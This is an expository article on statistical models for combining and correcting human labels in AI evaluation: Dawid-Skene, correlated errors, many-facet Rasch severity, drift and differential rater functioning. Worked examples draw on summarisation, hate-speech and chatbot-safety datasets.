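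People's errors overlap too. Kohli estimates that panels of ten people were equivalent to between 4.0 and 5.8 independent votes on these tasks. Kohli drew each label at random from the pool of 100, so the estimate mainly reflects that some items are hard for everyone. It wouldn't capture any extra overlap in errors among people from a similar background.

On subjective tasks, methods for catching careless workers can remove sincere dissenters instead. Fleisig, Orlikowski and colleagues (2025), in *Balancing Quality and Variation*, compared MACE, average kappa and CrowdTruth, a scoring system that Aroyo and Welty developed. They needed datasets in which earlier quality checks had identified the spammers, and only two of the 22 they considered were suitable. In one, 123 people, 19 of them spammers, had rated the same 350 items for harmful language. The other was a survey of 207 online workers,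 40 of them spammers.

All three methods worked best when they removed fewer than 5% of the labellers, although 15% to 19% were spammers. When they removed more, the average labels moved away from those of the genuine participants. On the survey, no method ever classified people more accurately than assuming that everybody was genuine. CrowdTruth, which was designed to preserve disagreement, reduced the variety of opinion most.

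Most spammers gave answers much like everyone else's, and those who stood out were unusually repetitive. A person who answers "no" to every question will agree with the majority most of the time if "no" is the most common answer, while a careful reader with an unusual view will agree less often. Fleisig and colleagues used the earlier quality checks to decide who counted as a spammer, so any mistakes in those checks affect the comparison.

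### When most labellers make the same mistake

Suppose five people label 100 posts as hostile or harmless. One of them speaks a dialect that the other four don't. Eighty posts are in standard English, and all five people label them correctly, 20 as hostile and 60 as harmless. The other 20 posts are friendly teasing in the dialect. The dialect speaker labels all of these harmless, and the other four people label them all hostile.

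The outsiders agree with one another on every post and with the speaker on about 80% of them, so average agreement across all pairs is 92%. Krippendorff's alpha is 0.83, above the 0.8 that Krippendorff recommended for firm conclusions.

The Dawid-Skene method begins with the majority vote, which makes 40 posts hostile. Measured against that guess, the outsiders have made no errors, while the speaker has missed half of the hostile posts. When the method recalculates the labels, it trusts the outsiders completely, and further rounds change nothing. Its estimates compare with the truth as follows:

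| | Dawid-Skene estimate | Truth |
|---|---|---|
| Hostile posts that outsiders flag | 100% | 100% |
| Harmless posts that outsiders flag | 0% | 25% |
| Hostile posts that the speaker flags | 50% | 100% |
| Harmless posts that the speaker flags | 0% | 0% |

The speaker, the only person who labelled everything correctly, is rated the worst labeller. MACE would similarly give the speaker a trust score of about 0.5 and each outsider a score of 1. If a manager then dismissed the speaker, agreement would rise to 100%.

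The method's arithmetic is correct. The labellers would have produced the same 500 labels if the dialect posts really were hostile and the speaker had excused them out of loyalty, so no calculation that uses only the labels can distinguish the two situations. A researcher who compared the posts by dialect would at least notice that all the disagreement concerned the dialect posts. If all five labellers had been outsiders, even that comparison would have shown no disagreement.

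Passonneau and Carpenter describe the general problem as "two wrongs make a right", because when two people make the same mistake, it counts as agreement. Even two labellers who always give the wrong answer to a yes-or-no question have a kappa of 1.

### The assumption that fails

The Dawid-Skene method assumes that labellers' errors are independent given the truth. For a harmless post, this means that one person flagging it doesn't change the chance that another will. In the example, each outsider flags 25% of the harmless posts. If their errors were independent, all four would flag the same post in only about 0.4% of cases (0.25⁴). In fact, all four flag the same 25% of harmless posts.

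*Surrogate Representation Inference for Text and Image Annotations* (2025) divides the assumption into two parts. Each person's mistakes must be independent of other people's, and a text may influence the labels only through its true category. The first failure here violates the second part, because the outsiders all react to the dialect as well as to hostility, even though they don't copy one another.

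Medical statisticians face the same difficulty when they use essentially the same model to estimate the accuracy of several diagnostic tests and no perfect test exists. The tests are often similar, for example because they detect the same substance in the blood. Ignoring this similarity biases estimates of both the tests' accuracy and how common the disease is, according to *Detecting departures from the conditional independence assumption in diagnostic latent class models*.

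### Getting information from outside the labels

One remedy is to include items with known answers. *VGGSounder* (2025), a set of labelled video clips, fixed the answers for a trusted subset of items and used each labeller's errors on that subset as the starting point for Dawid-Skene. Known answers would expose the outsiders in the example only if they included harmless posts in the dialect, because the outsiders would label posts in standard English correctly. The known answers can also be wrong. The trusted subset in VGGSounder had five independent labels per item, but all five labellers could share a blind spot.

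Even with good test items, the basic method still gives each labeller a single set of error rates. The outsiders' 25% false alarm rate is an average of 0% on standard English and 100% on the dialect, so it is wrong for both. *Optimal Fair Aggregation of Crowdsourced Noisy Labels using Demographic Parity Constraints* (2026) instead lets error rates vary with the group an item concerns. It also adjusts the combined labels so that different groups receive positive labels at similar rates. In the dialect example, that adjustment would remove some but not all of the false alarms, because a quarter of the standard English posts are hostile and none of the dialect posts are.

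Expert labels are another way to bring in outside information. For *Play Favorites* (2025), a study of whether AI raters favour their own output, three trained people rated every response. A separate team with more expertise labelled 210 randomly chosen responses, and the researchers used those labels to measure the first team's accuracy. A random sample works well for estimating overall accuracy, but it may contain very few examples of the kind of item that people misread. James also warns that experts with similar backgrounds can agree closely while amplifying a bias they share. For example, a panel of linguists who don't speak the dialect might repeat the outsiders' mistake.

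Researchers can also try to model the correlated errors directly. *Max-MIG* (2019) was designed for cases such as junior experts who have all taken advice from the same senior colleague. *CARE* (2026) applies the idea to AI raters. It estimates the quality of a response separately from hidden influences that several raters share, which may be linked to length or style. Its combined scores were more accurate than those from majority voting and simple averaging.

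Such models often need more information than the labels contain. Three labellers choosing between two categories can produce eight combinations of labels, and the frequencies of those combinations give seven independent numbers. The basic Dawid-Skene model already uses all seven, one to estimate how common the categories are and six to estimate two error rates for each labeller. Adding even one term for correlated errors leaves too little information for a unique answer. *An Iterative, Frequentist Approach for Latent Class Analysis* (Schoneberg, Kreienbrock and Campe, 2021) describes this problem for veterinary tests.

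More labellers provide more combinations of answers, but the researcher still has to decide whose errors are related. Keddie, Baerenbold and colleagues (2023), in *Estimating sensitivity and specificity of diagnostic tests using latent class models*, observe that it is often unclear whether tests are related at all, or only in patients who have the disease, or only in those who don't. *An Adaptive Method for Weak Supervision with Drifting Data* (2023) cites a proof that, without any assumption about how errors are related, combining labellers can't guarantee a better result than using the single most accurate one. For example, five labellers who always give the same answers are no more accurate together than one of them alone.

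A model of correlated errors applied to a larger version of the dialect example might correctly find that two hidden properties influence the labels. But it could not identify which was hostility and which was the dialect. Someone who understands the posts would have to do that.

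## How can a harsh labeller be told apart from a poor output?

A low rating can mean that an output is poor or that the labeller is hard to please. Labellers' average ratings often can't separate the two, because labellers rarely all rate the same outputs. The Council of Europe's *Many-Facet Rasch Measurement* (2009), a guide by the psychometrician Thomas Eckes, gives an example from a test of German as a foreign language. Eighteen trained examiners marked essays by 307 candidates on a scale from 2 to 5. Two examiners gave almost the same average mark, 3.45 and 3.48, but the first had marked better essays. If both had marked essays of average quality, their averages would have been an estimated 3.15 and 3.94.

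The many-facet Rasch model splits a rating into the quality of the output, the difficulty of the criterion and the severity of the labeller. Psychometricians developed it for examinations, and AI researchers have begun to apply it to labels.

### Severity, centrality, halo and drift

Severity is a labeller's tendency to choose lower categories than others would for the same item, and leniency is the opposite. Severity produces disagreements that all run in one direction. Two of the German examiners agreed on only five of the 21 essays they both marked, and the same examiner gave the higher mark on each of the other 16. Agreement can also hide severity. Another pair agreed on 12 of 20 essays, one of the best results in the group, but they were the two harshest examiners.

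On some scales, a lower score is more favourable. On a scale of hatefulness, for example, a severe labeller flags less, and *Rating the Raters* (2026), which applies the model to AI raters, follows this convention. *VetScore* (2026), a study of answers to veterinary questions, instead equates severity with sensitivity to potential harm. Anyone comparing such results has to check which way each scale runs.

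Centrality is a tendency to use only the middle of the scale. A labeller who never goes below 3 or above 5 on a seven-point scale makes good and bad outputs look more alike than they are. A halo effect occurs when an overall impression, or one striking feature, determines the ratings on several criteria. For example, a labeller who enjoys a chatbot's friendly tone might rate it highly for accuracy without checking its facts. Halo effects are hard to prove from ratings alone, because answers that are good in one respect are often good in others. Drift is a gradual change in a labeller's standards, so that the same output would get a different rating in August than in March.

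According to the Council of Europe guide, training can make examiners more consistent with themselves, but even extensive training seldom makes them interchangeable. The guide therefore favours training people to be consistent and using statistics to correct for the remaining differences in severity.

### How the model works

The Danish mathematician Georg Rasch published the basic model in 1960 for tests with right and wrong answers, and Mike Linacre extended it to examiners in 1989. The model is easiest to understand on a scale with two categories, low and high.

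Let p be the probability that a labeller gives an output the high rating. The model can't simply subtract severity from p, because the result could fall below 0. It uses the log-odds instead, ln(p / (1 − p)), which can take any value. Log-odds of 0 correspond to a probability of 50%, log-odds of 2 to 88%, and log-odds of −2 to 12%. The unit is called a logit. In the simplest version of the model:

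log-odds of the high rating = quality − severity

Quality and severity are on the same scale, so an output whose quality equals the labeller's severity has an even chance of the high rating.

Some criteria are harder to satisfy than others. It may be easier to write a coherent summary than a complete one, so the model also subtracts the difficulty of the criterion. A scale with more than two categories needs one more term. The model treats a seven-point scale as six steps, from 1 to 2, from 2 to 3 and so on, and gives each step a threshold that shows how hard it is to take. The full equation compares each category, k, with the one below it:

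ln(probability of k / probability of k − 1) = quality − difficulty − severity − threshold for k

Now set the difficulty and the threshold to 0, and suppose that a lenient labeller with a severity of −1 and a harsh one with a severity of +1 rate two outputs. For the better output, the lenient labeller's log-odds are 1 − (−1) = 2 and the harsh labeller's are 1 − 1 = 0. The probabilities of the high rating are:

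| | Lenient labeller (−1) | Harsh labeller (+1) |
|---|---|---|
| **Good output (quality 1)** | 0.88 | 0.50 |
| **Poor output (quality −1)** | 0.50 | 0.12 |

The harsh labeller gives a good output the high rating half the time, and the lenient labeller gives a poor output the high rating just as often. If the harsh labeller rated only good outputs and the lenient one only poor outputs, their ratings would look the same.

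### Why labellers have to overlap

The difference becomes visible when both people rate the same outputs. With the good output, the chance that only the lenient labeller gives the high rating is 0.88 × 0.50, or 0.44, and the chance that only the harsh one does is 0.12 × 0.50, or 0.06. The poor output has the same two chances, 0.44 and 0.06. Before rounding, the first kind of disagreement is 7.4 times as common as the second for both outputs, and it would be for an output of any other quality too. This is because quality disappears when one labeller's log-odds are subtracted from the other's:

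(quality − lenient severity) − (quality − harsh severity) = harsh severity − lenient severity = 2

Suppose a lenient labeller and a harsh one rate the same outputs and disagree about 84 of them. The lenient labeller gives the higher rating in 74 cases and the harsh one in 10. The estimated gap in severity is ln(74/10), or about 2 logits, and calculating it doesn't require knowing how good any of the outputs were.

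With more labellers and categories, software makes all these comparisons at once. It starts with a guess for every quality, difficulty, severity and threshold, works out the ratings they imply, and adjusts the guesses until the implied totals match the real ones. It needs a zero point, so researchers usually set the labellers' average severity to 0. The software can then calculate a "fair average" for each output, which estimates the rating a labeller of average severity would give it. One German candidate had a raw average of 4.33, which rounds to a 4, but a fair average of 4.84, enough for the top grade.

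Labellers can overlap indirectly. If Ana and Ben rate some of the same outputs, and Ben and Chloe rate others in common, Ana's ratings can be compared with Chloe's through Ben's. But if two groups of labellers have no outputs in common, directly or indirectly, raising every severity and quality estimate in one group by the same amount doesn't change the model's predictions. The model therefore can't be used to tell whether that group's labellers are harsher than the other's, or whether its outputs are better.

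In the German test, two examiners marked each essay, and one extra examiner re-marked two essays from each of the other 17. This connects all the examiners, but estimates that rest on two essays can be imprecise. A stronger design uses a linkage set, a collection of responses that most or all raters score. *Using Linkage Sets to Improve Connectedness in Rater Response Model Estimation* examines how the make-up of that set affects the results. Some AI developers already collect suitable data for other reasons. In *Learning to summarize from human feedback*, Stiennon, Ouyang and colleagues (2020) report that OpenAI usually gave each comparison to a single labeller but drew 10% to 20% of each labeller's questions from a shared pool to measure agreement.

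### Checking whether the model fits

Estimates of severity mean little if a labeller's ratings are erratic, so researchers compare each rating with the model's expected rating. They divide the difference by its standard deviation and square the result. The lenient labeller above should give the good output the high rating 88% of the time. A high rating gives a result of 0.14, and a low rating gives 7.4. These results average 1 for a labeller who behaves as the model predicts.

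The plain average is called outfit, and a few bizarre ratings can raise it sharply. Infit is a weighted average that gives less weight to ratings where the model's prediction was nearly certain, so it is better at detecting persistent inconsistency. The Council of Europe guide gives 0.5 to 1.5 as a common acceptable range for both, although some researchers prefer about 0.7 to 1.3. A high value suggests an erratic or idiosyncratic labeller. A low value means that the ratings are too predictable, perhaps because the labeller is copying a colleague.

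Jin and Eckes (2022) later judged infit unsuitable for detecting centrality, although the guide also treats low values as a possible sign of it. They found that infit could lead to wrong conclusions about centrality when some criteria were much harder than others. A more direct method is to give each labeller their own thresholds, which extends the standard model that Eckes and Jin (2021) call "severity only".

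On a three-point scale, with difficulty and severity both 0, a labeller with thresholds of −0.5 and 0.5 gives a response of quality 2 the top rating 81% of the time. A labeller with thresholds of −3 and 3 does so only 27% of the time. The second labeller is equally reluctant to give a response of quality −2 the bottom rating, so their widely spaced thresholds indicate centrality rather than harshness.

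*VetScore* used separate thresholds for each labeller to find out why students and practising vets disagreed about how harmful a claim could be. The thresholds differed substantially between people, and one practitioner was an outlier, but the study attributes the differences to people using the scale in systematically different ways rather than to careless scoring. An agreement coefficient alone would not have shown this.

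### Re-ranking OpenAI's summaries

In 2020, OpenAI trained models on people's choices between summaries of Reddit posts, then tested whether these "human-feedback" models could also summarise news articles. Labellers rated the news summaries from 1 to 7 for coverage, accuracy, coherence and overall quality. *Correcting Human Labels for Rater Effects in AI Evaluation* (Casabianca and Beiting-Parrish, 2026) reanalysed the results with the many-facet Rasch model, using 6,312 ratings from 15 labellers, covering 639 articles and 19 summarising systems.

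They expected labeller effects to matter more in AI labelling than in professional exam marking, where some research has found few large effects. Exam companies use large pools of experienced markers, while AI developers often use smaller, less thoroughly trained groups, in which a few unusual people can have more influence.

At least two labellers rated 371 of the summaries. Quadratic weighted kappa was 0.31 for coherence, 0.47 for overall quality, 0.48 for coverage and 0.50 for accuracy. These figures are low partly because most labellers gave so many 7s. The two ratings for accuracy were identical 68.5% of the time.

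Most labellers had severities near 0. Labellers 2, 6 and 8 were consistently lenient, while 4, 10 and 12 were mostly severe. Labeller 10 also had unusually wide thresholds for many systems. The paper correctly interprets these as a sign of centrality, although in one sentence it associates centrality with narrow thresholds.

The most striking result concerns the ranking. Stiennon and colleagues had reported these raw averages for overall quality:

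| System | Average rating | Average length (characters) |
|---|---|---|
| Lead-3 (the article's first three sentences) | 6.23 | 475 |
| T5, a model trained on news summaries | 5.92 | 316 |
| Human-written reference summaries | 5.54 | 314 |
| OpenAI's larger model, trained on news summaries | 5.40 | 300 |
| Larger human-feedback model | 5.25 | 175 |
| Smaller human-feedback model | 4.86 | 166 |

Casabianca and Beiting-Parrish averaged all four criteria and again found T5 ahead of the other models, followed by OpenAI's news-trained model and then the larger human-feedback model. Once they modelled the labellers' severity and centrality, the two human-feedback models ranked above all the other models, including T5, and above the human-written references. They conclude that raw averages can lead developers to choose a worse system, although they describe the analysis as a proof of concept.

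### Is the new ranking right?

The smaller human-feedback model trailed T5 by more than a point on overall quality, so labeller effects would have to be large to reverse their order. Casabianca and Beiting-Parrish say that some systems looked strong only because lenient labellers had rated them. But they also report that most labellers rated all 19 summaries of each article they worked on. When labellers do this, their harshness cancels out in a comparison of raw averages. Centrality, the tendency to rate near the middle of the scale, would shrink the gap but would not normally reverse the order.

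However, the design can't have been quite so balanced. The 639 articles had 6,312 ratings, or about ten each, so at least 48% of the articles can't have had ratings for all 19 summaries. Harsh labellers may therefore have rated some systems more often than others. Counting how many summaries each labeller rated from each system would show whether this could explain the change.

A more serious problem is that Casabianca and Beiting-Parrish fitted a separate model to each system. Each model has its own zero point, and they don't describe any step that puts the 19 sets of estimates on one scale. They warn readers not to compare the size of estimates between different kinds of model, but still rank the systems by estimates from separate models of the same kind.

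Suppose system A is one logit better than system B, but A's labellers are one logit harsher, so the two systems get the same ratings. If each system's model sets the average severity of its own labellers to 0, A's harsh labellers count as average, and the systems still appear equally good after the adjustment. If each model instead sets the average quality of its summaries to 0, every system gets the same average, whatever its real quality.

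One solution is to put all the summaries into a single model, so that each labeller has one severity throughout, and then average the estimated quality of each system's summaries. Another is to keep separate models but fix the labellers' severities, the criteria and the thresholds at the same values in each. Casabianca and Beiting-Parrish tried to include the system as a term in one model but couldn't estimate it, probably because each summary comes from only one system, so the model can't separate the quality of the summary from the quality of the system. The single model proposed here avoids this problem because it has no term for the system.

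Two more of their results suggest caution. When they fitted a simpler statistical model without labeller terms, the larger human-feedback model still overtook OpenAI's news-trained model, so correcting for labeller effects can't have caused that part of the change. The same labeller's estimated severity also varied from system to system. The labeller may really have been harsher towards some systems, but small samples and unconnected scales could produce the same pattern.

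Another possible weakness is the halo effect, in which a labeller's general impression of a summary guides the ratings on all four criteria. Those ratings were closely related, which Casabianca and Beiting-Parrish take as evidence that the criteria measure one underlying quality, but a halo effect would produce the same result. The model would then count one impression as four pieces of evidence. Many summaries had only one labeller, so all the evidence about them could come from one person's impression.

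The reanalysis includes no independent check, such as expert ratings of the disputed summaries. The original study offers some evidence, mostly in favour of the raw ratings. OpenAI's researchers were surprised that labellers preferred lead-3 to the human-written references, so they examined a sample of 143 comparisons. In 20, labellers had rated lead-3 at least three points higher. Thirteen of those 20 references left out a key point and ten added information that wasn't in the article, so the researchers judged the labellers' preference reasonable. This supports one part of the raw ranking, but it doesn't show whether T5 was better than the human-feedback models.

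Length is the best independent reason to think that the raw averages undervalue the human-feedback models. Their summaries were only about half as long as T5's, and longer summaries tended to get higher ratings. Stiennon and colleagues found that, at similar lengths, the larger human-feedback model nearly matched T5 but did not overtake it. A short summary that omits important facts may also deserve its lower rating. In any case, the effect of length is separate from labeller severity.

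A researcher could run a simpler test on the existing data by taking every article on which the same labeller rated summaries from both T5 and a human-feedback model, and counting how often each model's summary got the higher rating. A labeller's severity can't affect that comparison. Until someone does this, or experts rate the summaries without knowing where they came from, the reanalysis is good evidence that labellers used the scale differently but weak evidence that the human-feedback models were better.

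### Differences that severity doesn't capture

Two people can disagree often without either being harsher overall. In *Identifying Annotator Bias*, Amidei, Piwek and Willis (2020) analysed two judges' ratings of computer-generated questions. The judges scored ambiguity from 1 (clear) to 3 (ambiguous), and their agreement was low (kappa 0.21). The researchers used a graded response model, a relative of the Rasch model, to estimate how ambiguous a question must be before a judge is as likely to rate it above a given score as at or below it.

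| | Judge 1 | Judge 3 |
|---|---|---|
| Even chance of going above 1 | 0.601 | 0.173 |
| Even chance of giving 3 | 1.717 | 1.993 |

Judge 3 gave both the bottom and top scores less readily than Judge 1. The midpoint between the two thresholds is about 1.1 for both judges, so their overall severity is similar. But the range in which a 2 is the natural choice is 1.8 units wide for Judge 3 and 1.1 for Judge 1, so Judge 3 shows more centrality. When the same judges rated how much pairs of questions differed, kappa was 0.93 and their thresholds were almost identical.

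This method can show a manager which part of the scale needs a clearer definition. One question in the lower area of disagreement was "Where did the trust employ over 7,000 staff and manage another six sites?", which makes sense only to someone who knows which trust it means. The guidelines could specify whether missing context counts as ambiguity. However, like the summary reanalysis, the method fits each judge separately. Amidei and colleagues make the results comparable by requiring all judges to rate the same items, but even then the thresholds partly restate how often each judge used each score.

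Labellers also differ in how well they distinguish good outputs from bad ones, but the standard model assumes they are all equally good at it. Mignemi, Martinková and Paganin (2026), in *Dynamic Extended Generalized Many-Facet Rasch Model*, relax that assumption by multiplying the difference between quality and severity by a number for each labeller, called discrimination. For a labeller with a severity of 0 and a discrimination of 1, the two outputs from the first table have a 73% (good) and 27% (poor) chance of the high rating. With a discrimination of 0.25, the chances are 56% and 44%, so the ratings contain little information about quality. The model also lets a labeller's severity vary from one subject to the next, and estimates by how much.

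A single scale may not suit everyone, though. Cucco, Fontanella and colleagues (2026), in *Modeling Multi-Rater Behavior with Bayesian Nonparametric MIRT*, asked ten people to decide whether each of 3,000 social media comments about immigration was racist. One person flagged 379 comments and another flagged 1,575. If they differed only in severity, nearly all of the 379 should be among the 1,575, because both people would rank the comments in the same order but set different thresholds for calling one racist.

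Cucco and colleagues gave each person a threshold and a discrimination, and estimated from the data how many scales were needed. The model sorted the ten people into two groups, each with its own scale of racism. The scales had a correlation of 0.60, but a comment could be fairly high on one and lower on the other. Disagreement was concentrated on politically charged language. Calling one group severe would miss that the groups partly disagreed about what racism is. Ten people are too few to show how common either view is, but the result is a reason to check whether one scale fits before using it to correct anyone's ratings.

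### When standards change over time

Developers often compare ratings from different months to see whether a product has improved, so a change in the labellers can look like a change in the product. *Reliability of AI Agents* (Zhang and Esposito, 2026) describes an example at micro1, a company that recruits people for AI training and other remote work. Its AI agent conducts job interviews by video. Between March and August 2026, reviewers scored 2,611 recorded interviews in 14 batches, checking for faults such as interruptions, delays and frozen video.

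One reviewer worked alone until 21 May, when a stricter colleague joined and began to score about half of each batch. The two differed by 0.79 standard deviations, which would lower a batch's average by about 0.4 even if the agent hadn't changed. The raw scores levelled off, but after adjusting for the reviewers, Zhang and Esposito found that the agent had improved by 0.53 standard deviations over the period.

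The reviewers' severities could be compared because both scored interviews from the same batches. This overlap is weaker than if both had scored the same interviews. The comparison works only if neither reviewer systematically got the harder interviews and each reviewer's standards stayed the same.

Stiennon and colleagues were concerned that labellers' standards at OpenAI might change over time, which they called "labeler drift". They put the same kind of comparison, between human-written summaries and those of an early model, into most batches and tracked how often labellers preferred each, which stayed roughly constant. Mignemi and colleagues model the effects of rating order. In their model, a rating can depend on the quality of the previous item, so an average answer may seem worse after an excellent one. Raters' ability to distinguish good items from bad ones can also rise or fall during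 a session as they learn or get tired. They tested the model on ratings of smells and of clinical performance, not on AI labels, and it would not work on an AI dataset that doesn't record the order of the ratings.

These methods work best when labellers change in different ways or when something else stays fixed. If every reviewer at micro1 had become 0.2 standard deviations more lenient, the scores would have risen exactly as if the agent had improved. Zhang and Esposito could not have detected this from their adjusted scores, which treat each reviewer's severity as constant. But they also found that customer support tickets about interviews fell by about 10% a month relative to tickets about technical issues. This supports a real improvement, although interview tickets could also have fallen if a new group of users was less inclined to complain.

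### What if all the labellers are harsh?

The same difficulty arises even when nobody's standards change. Severity in the Rasch model is relative, because the average labeller has a severity of 0 by definition. Suppose the two labellers from the first example have severities of 1 and 3 when measured against the rubric. The model still estimates them at −1 and +1, which is two logits too low for both. An output that deserves a 3 then gets the ratings the model expects for an output of quality 1, so the model estimates its quality at 1 and fits the ratings perfectly. Adding more labellers from the same pool doesn't correct the error.

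If all the labellers in a pool are equally harsh towards every output, the order of the outputs and the distances between them are still correct, and training a reward model requires only those differences. Harshness does matter when a developer applies an absolute standard, such as releasing a chatbot only if its answers average at least 6 out of 7. It also matters when a developer compares ratings from two vendors whose labellers rated none of the same outputs.

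The Council of Europe guide recommends benchmark ratings or anchoring in such cases. Experts agree on ratings for a set of outputs, and the labellers then rate the same set without seeing the experts' answers. The researcher fixes the quality of those outputs at the agreed values, and the software estimates everything else. The experts now set the zero point, so a harsh pool gets a positive average severity. Alternatively, the researcher can fix the severity of a few labellers whose standards are known. Either way, the labellers' severity is relative to the experts, who may be too harsh or too lenient themselves.

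Anchoring corrects a shift that affects all outputs equally, but not harshness that varies with the group an item is about. It also doesn't correct habits that labellers share, such as rewarding confidence, so the model's quality estimates still include the effect of those habits.

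## Do labels depend on who the labeller is and whom the text is about?

The basic Rasch model gives each labeller a single severity across all items, but severity can change with the subject of the text. On a hatefulness scale, where higher severity means flagging less, someone might have a severity of −0.5 for comments about women and +0.5 for comments about men. Their average is 0, so they would look ordinary under the basic model, even though they flag insults to women more readily than equally bad insults to men.

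Psychometricians call this differential rater functioning. A single correction for severity can't fix it, because the labels would still be too high for some groups' comments and too low for others'.

### Three tests

Sachdeva and colleagues tested for differential rater functioning in three ways. The simplest is to fit separate models. They fitted one Rasch model to comments about Black people and another to comments about white people, keeping the difficulty of the survey questions the same in both. Anyone who had rated both kinds of comment then had two severities, and the difference between them is the labeller's lean:

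lean = severity for comments about white people − severity for comments about Black people

A positive lean means the labeller flags hatred of Black people more readily. Raising e to the power of the lean gives an odds ratio, which is 1.42 for a lean of 0.35. If a labeller with that lean has a 50% chance of choosing the higher of two neighbouring ratings for a comment about a white person, the chance is 59% for an equally hateful comment about a Black person.

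Another test keeps all the comments in one model and adds a term for each combination of labeller and target:

log-odds of the higher rating = hatefulness − difficulty − severity − threshold + labeller-by-target term

The term is positive if a labeller rates comments about that group as more hateful than the labeller's general severity would predict. Each term has its own significance test, so a manager can use this method to find individuals whose labels need review. The method requires many ratings from each person.

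The last test uses group-by-target terms, such as one for all Asian labellers who rate comments about Black people. Pooling labellers makes better use of sparse data, but it gives a group average that may not fit any particular member.

All three tests measure relative differences. If Black labellers rate attacks on Black people as more hateful than white labellers do, the tests can't show whether one group overreacts or the other misses something.

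### Hate speech and its targets

Sachdeva and colleagues applied the tests to the Measuring Hate Speech corpus, a collection of comments from Reddit, YouTube and Twitter. Labellers answered ten questions about each comment, including how disrespectful it was, whether it dehumanised its target and whether it called for violence. Together, the answers place the comment on a scale from support for a group, through neutral remarks and prejudice, to calls for genocide. Labellers also recorded which groups the comment targeted and could state their own race, gender, religion and politics.

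The separate questions can reveal differences that a yes-or-no label hides. One comment argued that there are more male comedians because women don't need to be funny to have sex. Women found it more disrespectful, insulting and humiliating than men did, but both groups mostly agreed that it wasn't hate speech. Agreement coefficients didn't help find such patterns, since Krippendorff's alpha was about as high among Black labellers as among white ones.

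Among the 4,276 Black or white labellers who had rated comments about both races, the median lean was 0.35 for Black labellers (an odds ratio of 1.42) and −0.03 for white labellers (an odds ratio of 0.97). Each group was therefore more sensitive to comments about itself, though leans varied widely within both groups. One sentence in the paper reads "more lenient", which contradicts its results.

White labellers were the majority, so they largely set the average from which severity is usually measured. Their lean close to 0 therefore doesn't show that they were neutral. The gap of 0.38 between the two medians is the meaningful figure.

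Most of the labeller-by-target terms were not statistically significant, but this is only weak evidence that most individuals have no lean. The corpus contains only 7,333 ratings of comments about white people, an average of at most 1.7 for each of the 4,276 labellers, so a real lean would be hard to detect. Among the labellers whose terms passed a loose threshold (p < 0.10), white labellers tended to be less sensitive to attacks on Black people, and Black labellers to attacks on white people. Chance would not produce that pattern, although it would produce some significant results in a test of thousands of people.

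Sachdeva and colleagues used 55,603 ratings and eight racial categories to test 64 combinations of labeller group and target group, each with its own term. White, Black, Asian and Middle Eastern labellers were all significantly more sensitive to comments about their own group. The evidence is strong for white and Black labellers (p = 0.0001 and 0.0007), but the results for Asian and Middle Eastern labellers (p of about 0.02) would not remain significant after a standard correction for eight such comparisons. Latinx labellers showed no significant effect despite a large sample, and most of the terms for labellers rating comments about other groups were small.

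Labellers' politics, gender and religion were also linked to how sensitive they were to comments about Black people. Liberals were more sensitive than conservatives, women more than men, and non-religious labellers more than Christians. Income and education made no significant difference.

One weakness is that labellers themselves decided whom each comment targeted, and they agreed only moderately (alpha was 0.67 for race). Someone who feels that a comment attacks their group may be more likely both to record the group as its target and to rate it as hateful, which could exaggerate the effect.

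### Safety ratings of chatbot conversations

Similar questions arise when people judge whether a chatbot's answers are safe. Aroyo, Taylor and colleagues (2023), in *DICES Dataset*, recruited 123 Americans to rate 350 conversations in which people had tried to provoke a chatbot into saying something harmful. They removed 19 labellers for poor work, such as rushing or giving every conversation the same label. The other 104 supplied 36,400 overall ratings. Everyone rated every conversation, so no group had an easier set and, unlike in most labelling projects, the groups' raw averages can be compared directly.

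Asian labellers rated 39.1% of the conversations unsafe and white labellers 28.7%. The figure for everyone else was 33.9%, but that category combines Black, Latine and multiracial labellers and may hide differences between them. Age and gender had no clear effect.

A Rasch-style model of the same ratings, with terms for each labeller, each conversation and each combination of race and topic, suggests that the gap between Asian and white labellers depends on the topic, though the evidence for this is weak. The gap was 1.05 logits (95% confidence interval about 0.1 to 2.0) on conversations about gender and sexuality, and about 0.4 on health. The intervals are wide because the comparison includes only 21 Asian and 25 white labellers. Collecting 350 ratings from each person gives a precise estimate for that person, but it doesn't make 21 people more representative of Asian Americans.

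Individuals differed more than these groups did. In *Systematic Comparison of Two Approaches for Evaluating and Using Rater-Mediated Performance Assessments*, Niu, Bradley and colleagues fitted a many-facet Rasch model to the ratings of five randomly chosen DICES labellers. The labellers' severities ranged from −0.83 to 1.66, a spread of 2.49 logits, and the most severe labeller found almost nothing unsafe.

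The overall "unsafe" label also applies if a labeller answers "yes" to any of 16 questions, which range from serious harm to political bias and product endorsements. One group could therefore apply the label more often because it is more alert to danger or because it is stricter about political opinions. Niu and colleagues conclude that the questions don't measure a single property. However, the largest pattern their model left unexplained has the weight of about 1.6 questions, and their paper's rule of thumb treats anything below 2 as consistent with a single property.

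Which group is more accurate depends on whose labels are treated as correct. Google's in-house safety experts, who write rating guidelines, had also labelled the conversations. Their label differed from the crowd's majority vote in 34% of cases. The experts said "unsafe" and the crowd "safe" in 30%, and the reverse happened in 4%. By the experts' standard, the crowd flagged too few conversations, and Asian labellers' overall rate was closer to correct. But they may not have flagged the same conversations as the experts.

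In simulations with teams drawn from the DICES labellers, more racially mixed teams were more reliable (a correlation of 0.58), but they also tended to be larger, and averaging more people improves reliability whoever they are. Average reliability rose from 62.2% for teams of three to 65.8% for teams of six and 70.3% for teams of ten. To isolate the effect of diversity, the simulations would have to compare mixed and uniform teams of the same size. Reliability also measures only how repeatable a team's verdict is, so a mixed team could be less reliable and still be better if its members notice different kinds of harm.

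### Labellers from the groups discussed

Goyal, Kivlichan and colleagues (2022), in *Is Your Toxicity My Toxicity?*, recruited a pool of African American labellers, a pool of LGBTQ labellers, and a control pool of people who were neither, all of them Americans. Five people from each pool rated each of 25,500 comments on news articles. A third of the comments mentioned African Americans, a third mentioned LGBTQ people and a third mentioned neither.

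The table shows the control pool's odds of choosing each label, divided by the odds for the other pools. A figure below 1 means the control pool was less likely to choose the label.

| Label | Control compared with African American pool | Control compared with LGBTQ pool |
|---|---|---|
| Toxic | 0.99 (not significant) | 0.96 |
| Attack on identity | 0.94 | 0.91 |
| Insult | 1.07 | 0.93 |
| Profanity | 0.95 | 0.96 |
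| Threat | 0.71 | 0.82 |

Apart from threats, which were rare, these differences are small. If the LGBTQ pool called 20% of comments toxic, an odds ratio of 0.96 would mean the control pool called a little over 19% toxic. With 382,500 sets of ratings, even a gap that small is statistically significant. The screening may also have made the pools more alike, because the vendor chose candidates who scored best on 50 questions with set answers.

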